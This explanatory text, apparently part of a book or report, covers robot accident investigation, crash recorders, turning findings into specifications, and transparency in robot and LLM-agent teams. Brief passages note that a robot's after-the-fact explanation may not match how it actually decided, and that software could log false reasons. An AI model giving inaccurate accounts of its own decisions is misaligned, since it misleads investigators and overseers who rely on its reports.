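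Investigators also need to question witnesses carefully. *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* (Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues) reports that people may describe a robot as shy or odd, whereas a flight crew would be unlikely to call a control system "a bit aggressive". In *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021) developed online interviews in which people play witnesses to the aftermath of a robot accident, partly to learn what witnesses notice and remember.

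A reason logged at the time of a decision is better evidence than an explanation a talking robot gives afterwards. Salvini and colleagues warn that the later explanation may not match how the robot decided, and that a judge may trust it too readily.

### Recorder rules for vehicles

Vehicle recorders are much more established than robot recorders, but most store the physical details of a crash. US rules specify what a car's recorder must store if the manufacturer chooses to fit one. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule that extends the pre-crash record from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the recording rate from two readings a second to ten. The European Union has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024.

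UN Regulation No. 157, an international rule for cars that keep themselves in lane, also requires a log of when the automated system was on, when it asked the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. In the Tempe crash, records like these would have shown the car's speed, the use of automatic mode and the operator's late reaction, but not that the software classified the woman as a vehicle and then as a bicycle.

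Cruise broke NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes within set times (National Law Review, *Cruise Agrees to Consent Order with NHTSA*, 2024). The public may also expect the vehicles to keep detailed crash records. Salvini and colleagues cite a survey in which 73% of respondents expected a ban on self-driving software that could not recall the details of a collision.

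### Privacy, liability, storage and control

A recorder in a care robot may film a patient in her bedroom. Designers can leave images out, but then investigators in the hospital example would know only that the robot had detected a curtain. A reasonable compromise would be to delete images quickly unless the robot detects a collision or someone reports one.

Storing still images is not a big problem. The example image in the draft standard is 307,200 bytes, so recording one every ten seconds produces 2.7 gigabytes a day, or 5.3 gigabytes in the draft's text format. A 64-gigabyte memory card would hold 12 days of images in that format. Raw data from a driverless car with many cameras takes far more space.

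Overwriting is a more serious concern. A recorder that holds 400 sensor records, one made every two seconds, covers just over 13 minutes. If a patient lies on the floor for an hour before anyone finds her, a robot that keeps running will have overwritten the records of the accident. The draft should require the recorder to stop after an accident, but it does not.

Manufacturers may also fear that a detailed log will help people sue them. US law partly addresses this fear in NTSB investigations. The NTSB does not assign blame, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a civil action for damages. Aviation investigators work on a similar principle, so that people can speak openly. But an injured person still needs evidence, and a rule that also kept the log out of court could leave her with none. Logs can also help the accused, as Paul's log did to some extent.

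Control of the data seems to be the hardest problem. Bremner and colleagues note that carmakers have let only their own experts see the data from partly autonomous cars, and argue that the value of outside scrutiny outweighs fears about liability. Companies sometimes have better reasons to withhold data. Salvini and colleagues mention that Apple and Amazon refused to give customers' data to the police in order to protect privacy.

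Winfield, Winkle and colleagues would put an independent investigator in charge and include one of the manufacturer's engineers in the team. In 2020, however, they knew of no body for robot accidents comparable to Britain's air accident investigators. The Cruise case suggests that a sealed copy of the log should also go to an independent body straight after a collision. A company would then gain little by leaving something out of its report, though the copy wouldn't help if the company's software had logged false reasons.

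### Turning findings into specifications

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues recommend a method called why-because analysis for finding out what to change. Investigators draw a graph of events and test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. In their fictional example, an older woman called Rose falls at home and her robot raises no alarm. It had lost its connection to the hub that links it to the home's sensors. It had asked for help with this, but it had asked Rose, who probably didn't understand the problem. The investigators recommend that the robot alert an engineer over a backup connection instead. An engineer could write this as:

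□ (connection lost ⇒ ◇ engineer alerted)

This formula would allow the robot to wait a week, so the specification also needs a time limit. A runtime monitor could then check the specification in every home.

Uber changed its software in a similar way after the Tempe crash, partly because of its own reviews and partly because of the NTSB's findings:

| At the time of the crash | After the changes |
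|---|---|
| The software discarded an object's earlier positions when its classification changed | It keeps them |
| It held back the brakes for one second in an emergency | It can brake at once |
| It did not brake hard if a collision was unavoidable | It brakes hard to make the collision less severe |
| Volvo's own emergency braking was off in automatic mode | It stays on |

The NTSB also recommended that NHTSA require companies that test such cars on public roads to submit safety assessments. NHTSA (2020) replied to this recommendation.

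Uber then ran the sensor data recorded in the crash through its new software. It reported that the software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is good evidence that the changes dealt with this crash, although Uber did the test itself. It is weaker evidence about other pedestrians, who may walk faster or step out from behind a parked van, so engineers should also vary the recorded scene. They also need to check for new faults, since Uber had introduced the one-second delay to prevent false alarms and removing it could bring them back. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour.

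## Transparency in teams of robots and agents

A log from one robot can show why that robot acted, but when several robots share a job, a failure may come from the communication between them. Suppose three drones are each searching part of a hillside for a missing walker. One lands with a broken motor, and the other two change course. Besides each drone's position and battery level, the rescue coordinator needs to know which drone is searching which area, why the two changed course, and whether they are still working towards the same goal.

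The question about the goal is easy to overlook. Suppose a farmer finds the walker, and the coordinator tells the drones to stop searching and guide the rescue party to the walker. The eastern drone is behind a ridge, so it misses the message and keeps searching. Its own display shows no fault because it is still doing its old job correctly.

In *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) treat a team as two or more members who interact through specified roles to reach shared goals. Members of a group are largely independent. For example, three drones flown over the same hill by different press photographers would be a group, and nobody on the ground would need to know why one of them had left.

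### One drone, the plan and the interaction

After the middle drone lands, the other two split its area between them. The coordinator might ask three kinds of question:

| Subject | Question | Answer | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone | Why did the middle drone land? | "Its rear motor failed." | That drone's log |
| The team's plan | Why is the western drone searching the middle? | "The middle drone landed, and the eastern drone has enough battery for only half the area." | The rule for sharing out tasks, and the state of all three drones at the time |
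| The interaction | Why has nobody searched the strip by the stream? | "Both drones keep entering it at the same time and giving way to each other." | The combined history of both drones |

A program that explains a single BDI agent can be used to answer the question about the motor. The question about the plan is harder because the western drone may never have received the eastern drone's battery level. A central planner that assigns the tasks can provide the reason, but if the drones negotiate, someone has to piece the reason together from their messages.

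The unsearched strip is a different kind of problem because nobody programmed the drones to avoid it, so no belief or goal in either drone's program corresponds to the gap. Each drone follows a rule to turn back when another drone is within 50 metres. If the coordinator asks either drone why it turned back, it truthfully answers that another drone was 40 metres away. She could get 20 faithful explanations like this without learning why the strip is still unsearched.

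To find the cause, an engineer would have to line up the two logs in time, which requires synchronized clocks, and look for a pattern. She could then test her explanation in a simulation by delaying one drone ten seconds. If a drone then searches the strip, the simultaneous arrivals were the cause.

In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) programmed small robots to surround an object and push it together. If one robot leaves the formation, the team stops pushing and surrounds the object again. The other robots also pause if an operator moves one by hand. Someone looking at a stationary robot may therefore find nothing wrong with it, because it stopped in response to another robot or another person's command.

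### Observability, predictability and directability

A coordinator who understands why the strip is unsearched must also be able to do something about it. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from how team members depend on one another. Some dependencies are required, as when people have to carry a stretcher because a drone can't. Others are optional, as when a drone reports that fog is coming in. Johnson and colleagues suggest that managing the optional ones well often separates great teams from good ones.

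They derive three requirements for teamwork, which apply to people as well as machines:

| Requirement | Meaning | What the coordinator needs from the drones | What the drones need from her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Members can see the relevant parts of one another's status and knowledge | A map that shows the strip as unsearched | A signal that she has sent people to the stream |
| Predictability | Members can rely on one another's actions when they plan their own | A drone with a low battery always hands over its area before it leaves | She answers requests within a minute |
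| Directability | Members can influence one another by orders, advice or warnings | She can tell the eastern drone to wait | They can ask her to clear a landing place |

The last column resembles Lyons's two-way account of transparency. Johnson and colleagues use "predictability" more broadly than researchers on robot motion do, because they include legibility in it.

A team can meet one requirement and fail another. For example, a search coordinator might see a gap on her map but be unable to order a drone to wait, so she can't keep the search from failing. Johnson and colleagues point to a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen in which scientists directed a distant robot in a desert. The scientists couldn't watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to sort out problems. They also didn't know why it made certain decisions, and they had no authority over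 some of its actions.

Designers should show each team member only what they need. Johnson and colleagues aim for *sufficient* observability, predictability and directability, because too much information can be as harmful as too little. They list each task, who could perform it, and who could help. For example, a robot may not always recognise a coffee mug, while a person nearby always can. To help, the person needs to see which object the robot has picked out, know when it will ask for help, and be able to correct it, but doesn't need to know its wheel speeds.

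Members of a team don't all need the same information. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divides a team's shared mental model into a model of the task, covering goals and procedures, and a model of the team, covering roles and what members expect of one another. Gao and colleagues favour a theory in which each member has a different but compatible picture of the situation. For example, a drone technician needs motor temperatures, while a medic needs the walking time to the casualty. But if they use different map references for the same stream, the medic may walk to the wrong place.

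These are arguments about design, and they don't show how much a team gains from meeting the requirements. Johnson and colleagues illustrate their method with their own entry in a 26-team robotics competition, but competing teams differ in too many ways for a result to isolate the effect of one method.

### Where the IEEE standard stops

The IEEE transparency standard covers how subsystems interact but not how transparent one system is to another, so whether it covers the drones' messages depends on what counts as one system. If a company sells the three drones and their planner as a single product, a handover between drones is an interaction among subsystems, and the standard covers it. If three rescue services each bring their own drone, the same handover is between separate systems and falls outside the standard.

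Each drone can still be transparent to people under the standard, but no level requires the western drone to be able to find out why the middle one stopped. This gap matters more when the drones have different owners, because no single company then holds all the logs. The rescue services could partly close it by agreeing on a common clock, a log format and a standard handover message that includes the reason.

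### Two people and nine robots

Most transparency experiments have one operator. Patel and colleagues believed theirs was the first to study transparency with several people and several robots. Eighteen students worked in pairs, and each pair had eight minutes to move six objects into a goal area using nine small robots. Each student viewed the robots through a tablet's camera and could give orders by dragging virtual copies of the robots or objects. If both students gave the same robot an order, it followed the later one.

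Each pair played four games with different displays:

- One gave no information about the robots or the partner's commands.
- One put labels and arrows on the robots in the camera picture, and showed the partner's commands there too.
- One put panels at the edges of the screen, with icons for the robots and objects and a list of the partner's last three commands. A student could also reserve an object, which marked it in red on the partner's screen.
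- One combined the labels and the panels.

Students felt they understood their partner's intentions and actions best with the combined display and worst with no information. For understanding the robots, however, they rated the labels alone highest and the combined display below both the labels and the panels. The combined display included everything in the labels, so the extra information may have made the robots harder to understand. This fits Johnson and colleagues' warning about too much information.

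The pairs' scores did not differ significantly between displays. Patel and colleagues suspect that practice hid any difference, because the pairs improved from game to game. With only nine pairs, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit. The students rated their own understanding, so the ratings show how well they felt they understood their partners, not how well they actually understood them. Ten students preferred labels and eight preferred panels, which is about the split expected by chance, so it is weak evidence for Patel and colleagues' conclusion that people prefer labels.

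### Watching two agents at once

Adding agents can make supervision harder even if the amount of work stays the same. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (2023), Xu, Yu and colleagues asked 12 students to supervise two kinds of simulated agent. One recommended unmanned vehicles for missions, and the other kept a ship on course. The students did the same total number of tasks whether they watched one agent at a time or two together.

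| | One agent at a time | Two agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (higher is worse) | 39.8 | 48.3 |
| Self-rated situation awareness (higher is better) | 25.0 | 16.6 |

Students had lower situation awareness when watching two agents of different kinds at once (15.1) than when watching two of the same kind (18.2). When they watched one agent at a time, switching between kinds made no significant difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that different agents require different mental models and that the two agents compete for attention.

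In a second experiment, 22 students used displays that showed either the agents' status alone or their status and some of their reasoning. Adding the reasoning raised accuracy from about 75% to 82%, lowered workload and improved situation awareness. This is encouraging, though the fuller display also did some of the students' work by calculating scores for the vehicles and helping diagnose abnormal readings from the ship.

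The two agents didn't exchange tasks or affect each other, so the students were supervising two separate jobs. The experiment shows that divided attention impairs supervision, but it doesn't cover the harder problem of working out how two agents affect each other.

### Erratic teammates

In *"Good Enough" Agents*, Rodriguez (2023) found a case in which a team did not do worse when its members became less reliable. In an online game, 104 people each worked with two software agents to catch a faster opponent in a square arena. One agent, the chaser, always headed for the opponent's current position. The other, the interceptor, headed for where the opponent was going to be. The agents could not communicate with the person.

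As one of the experiment's two manipulations, Rodriguez made both teammates erratic by randomly shifting the points they were aiming for. The more reliable teammates were erratic about 10% of the time and the less reliable ones about 75%. Each person played 20 rounds with only one version.

| Average catches per round | More reliable teammates | Less reliable teammates |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.45 | 1.38 |
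| Chaser | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Interceptor | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| Whole team | 3.50 | 3.87 |

The team with erratic members caught slightly more, and almost all of this statistically significant difference came from the chaser. When the chaser worked properly, the opponent could lead it around the edge of the arena. Rodriguez suggests that the random shifts made the chaser behave more like an interceptor, which made it harder for the opponent to avoid.

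Neither people's workload nor their trust in their teammates differed significantly between the versions. People may not have noticed the erratic behaviour, since each spell lasted only about two seconds. The experiment is also limited in what it can show about unreliability, because the errors were brief and changed the agents' paths without ever stopping them. A drone that sometimes crashes would not improve a search in this way.

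The result does show that engineers can't judge a team by how closely each member follows its program. In an explanation of the chaser alone, its random movements would have appeared as faults. Engineers would have had to compare whole teams to see that these movements helped.

### From nine robots to a swarm

Patel and colleagues describe their tablet system as a human-swarm interface, but it gave each robot its own icon, which would be impractical with 500 robots. Another feature, which may suit large swarms better, lets an operator drag the virtual copy of an object to its destination and leaves the robots to arrange themselves around the object. The operator then watches the object and needs to look at individual robots only if it stops moving.

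Showing averages for a swarm, as Theodorou and colleagues suggest, would also save space, but an average can hide robots that are in trouble. Suppose 50 drones have an average battery level of 60%. They may all be at 60%, or 30 may be full while 20 are empty and about to crash. A designer could show the lowest battery level and the number of drones below a safe limit alongside the average.

Neither measure would explain behaviour that arises from the interaction, such as a swarm splitting in two around a tree and never rejoining. The experiments with nine robots and two agents give little guidance on whether people could understand a display of such patterns, so designers of large swarms would have to test this themselves.

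### Ten steps in a row

A team also needs more things to go right. Suppose that handing over the middle drone's area takes ten steps, from detecting the broken motor to confirming the new routes. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

If a handover has ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, about one handover in ten will fail. A display of the separate steps would therefore make the handover look more reliable than it is. For the whole handover to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

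The steps may not be independent in practice. If the only possible failure is a radio failure that stops all ten at once, the handover succeeds 99% of the time. If no two steps ever fail in the same handover, it succeeds 90% of the time. The true figure must lie between these limits. Assuming independence can therefore greatly understate the chance of success, but can overstate it by only about 0.4 percentage points.

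It can be dangerously optimistic to assume that backups fail independently. Suppose two drones fly over the same field and each has a 90% chance of spotting a walker. If their mistakes are independent, both miss him only 1% of the time. But if they use the same software and it mistakes his grey jacket for a rock, the second drone will probably miss him too. In the worst case, both miss him 10% of the time, as often as one drone would alone.

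### Five robots and 100,000 states

Verification of a team also has to cover combinations of what its members are doing. If a robot can be in any of ten states, such as "searching" or "returning to base", five robots have:

10⁵ = 100,000 joint states

A model checker can handle this number. But ten states is very few for a robot, and each extra robot multiplies the total by ten, so ten robots have ten billion joint states.

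Compositional verification avoids most of this by checking each robot separately. Engineers specify what each robot may assume about the others and what it must guarantee, as they can for the parts of a single robot. While checking one robot, they replace the other four with a much simpler model, which might record only whether the nearest robot is far away, close or out of contact. Each check then covers 10 × 3 = 30 combinations, and five checks cover 150. If all five robots run the same program in the same role, one check of 30 may be enough.

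This saving depends on several assumptions. The simple model has to allow for everything the other robots might do. If it leaves out a drone that drifts in the wind after its motor fails, the proof doesn't cover that case. Something must also guarantee each assumption. Five robots may each assume that their messages arrive, but none can guarantee this if a hill blocks the radio.

The reasoning also must not be circular if it is meant to prove that something good will eventually happen. Suppose two robots meet in a doorway, and each guarantees that it will move once the other has moved. Both can keep this guarantee by standing still forever. Circular assumptions can be safe when the requirement is only that nothing bad happens. If each robot stays in its own area for the next second provided that the others have done so until now, and all of them start in their own areas, then none will ever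 be the first to stray.

Engineers also have to make sure that the separate guarantees together ensure the team achieves its goal. Both search drones can keep their distance and keep returning to unsearched ground, as specified, and still never search the strip by the stream. The checks would reveal this only if someone had specified that the team must search the whole hillside and then tried to derive that requirement from the drones' guarantees.

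Joint tasks are probably the hardest to divide into parts that engineers can check separately. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a French army challenge in which people in a vehicle work with robots in the field. The open questions include how to guarantee that a robot will retrace its path when it loses communication, and how a ground robot and a drone can disable a trap together. Engineers can mostly check the retracing by itself because a robot can do it alone, but disabling the trap may depend on what both machines do at the same moment.

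### Why teams of language-model agents fail

Software agents built on language models often work in teams too, dividing up a job or debating an answer. They usually communicate in ordinary language, so an observer can read every message. This makes their exchanges far easier to observe than those of most robots, but it hasn't made the teams reliable.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that a team's failures can differ from those of its members in two ways. Interaction can make an existing kind of failure more or less common, and it can create new kinds. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied both kinds in more than 1,600 records from seven popular systems. They based their classification on a close analysis of 150 records and identified 14 types of failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer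 for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises their three categories:

- poor system design, such as unclear roles or missing constraints
- misalignment between agents, such as conflicting goals or different ideas of how far the work has got
- weak checking of the results

The three-drone search could fail in all three ways. The strip by the stream might be left unassigned, one drone might still be pursuing an old goal, and the team might declare the search complete without checking the map.

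Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which teams of openly available models answered questions in fields such as medicine, finance and ethics, and wrote computer code. The researchers used language models to label the errors in 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. The agents failed to correct or recover from a mistake in 94.9% of these debates, and had a problem with how they reached agreement in 83.4%.

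The 94.9% is less surprising than it looks, since a debate that ends in a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct something. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative:

| Share of debates with this error | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Sticking to a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

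Successful teams made reasoning errors as often as failed ones but were more likely to recover. The labelling program was not given the outcomes of the successful debates, but the main labels for the failed ones came from a process designed to describe failures, which may exaggerate some of the differences.

Debate still did more good than harm overall. In about 21% of the debates, a majority that started out wrong ended up right, while in about 4% a correct majority went wrong. On ethics questions the pattern was reversed, with wrong majorities corrected in 3% of debates and correct majorities going wrong in 12%. Agents who were right but outnumbered changed the group's answer in 6% of all debates and failed to in 14%.

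Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, although one might expect it to under simple majority voting. If each agent is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. This advantage shrinks if the agents share blind spots or copy one another, and it reverses on questions that most agents get wrong. If each is right only 30% of the time, a majority of three is right 22% of the time and a majority of seven 13%.

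Giving the agents a way to look things up helped much more, cutting the failure rate on questions that required several facts from 74.6% to 36.4%. Pitre and colleagues also trained a program to predict some failures one round ahead, using signs such as changing answers and disagreement but not the text of the messages. For premature agreement, its predictions were right in 66% of debates, compared with 56% for a program that never gave a warning. This is a modest gain, but the same signs would be easy to show to a human supervisor. The display could also keep each agent's first answer, recorded before it had read the others', so that the supervisor can still see a correct minority view after the agents agree.

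These debates differ from the work of a robot team. They involved little tool use and no long projects, and an agent could change its answer without penalty, whereas a drone can't undo a flight in the wrong direction.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested longer tasks, including web research, software repair and planning in a game. It compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, all with the same tools and computing budget. The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning, where each step depends on the last, a team whose members worked independently succeeded at 70% fewer tasks than a single agent.

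Kim and colleagues attribute the losses partly to communication. A single agent has its whole history available, while team members have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it. Using a team also tended to lower performance on tasks that a single agent already got right more than 45% of the time. The researchers report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in those with a coordinator, but these figures come from the agents' working records, so they don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

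The simplest remedy may therefore be to use one agent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites a 2026 study by Xu and others in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at much lower cost. A single agent also leaves only one record to inspect. Some jobs, such as searching a hillside, need several robots, but many software teams have no such requirement.

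Agreement between agents can also mislead a supervisor. If several agents give the same answer, she can count this as independent confirmation only if she has checked that they could not exchange answers.
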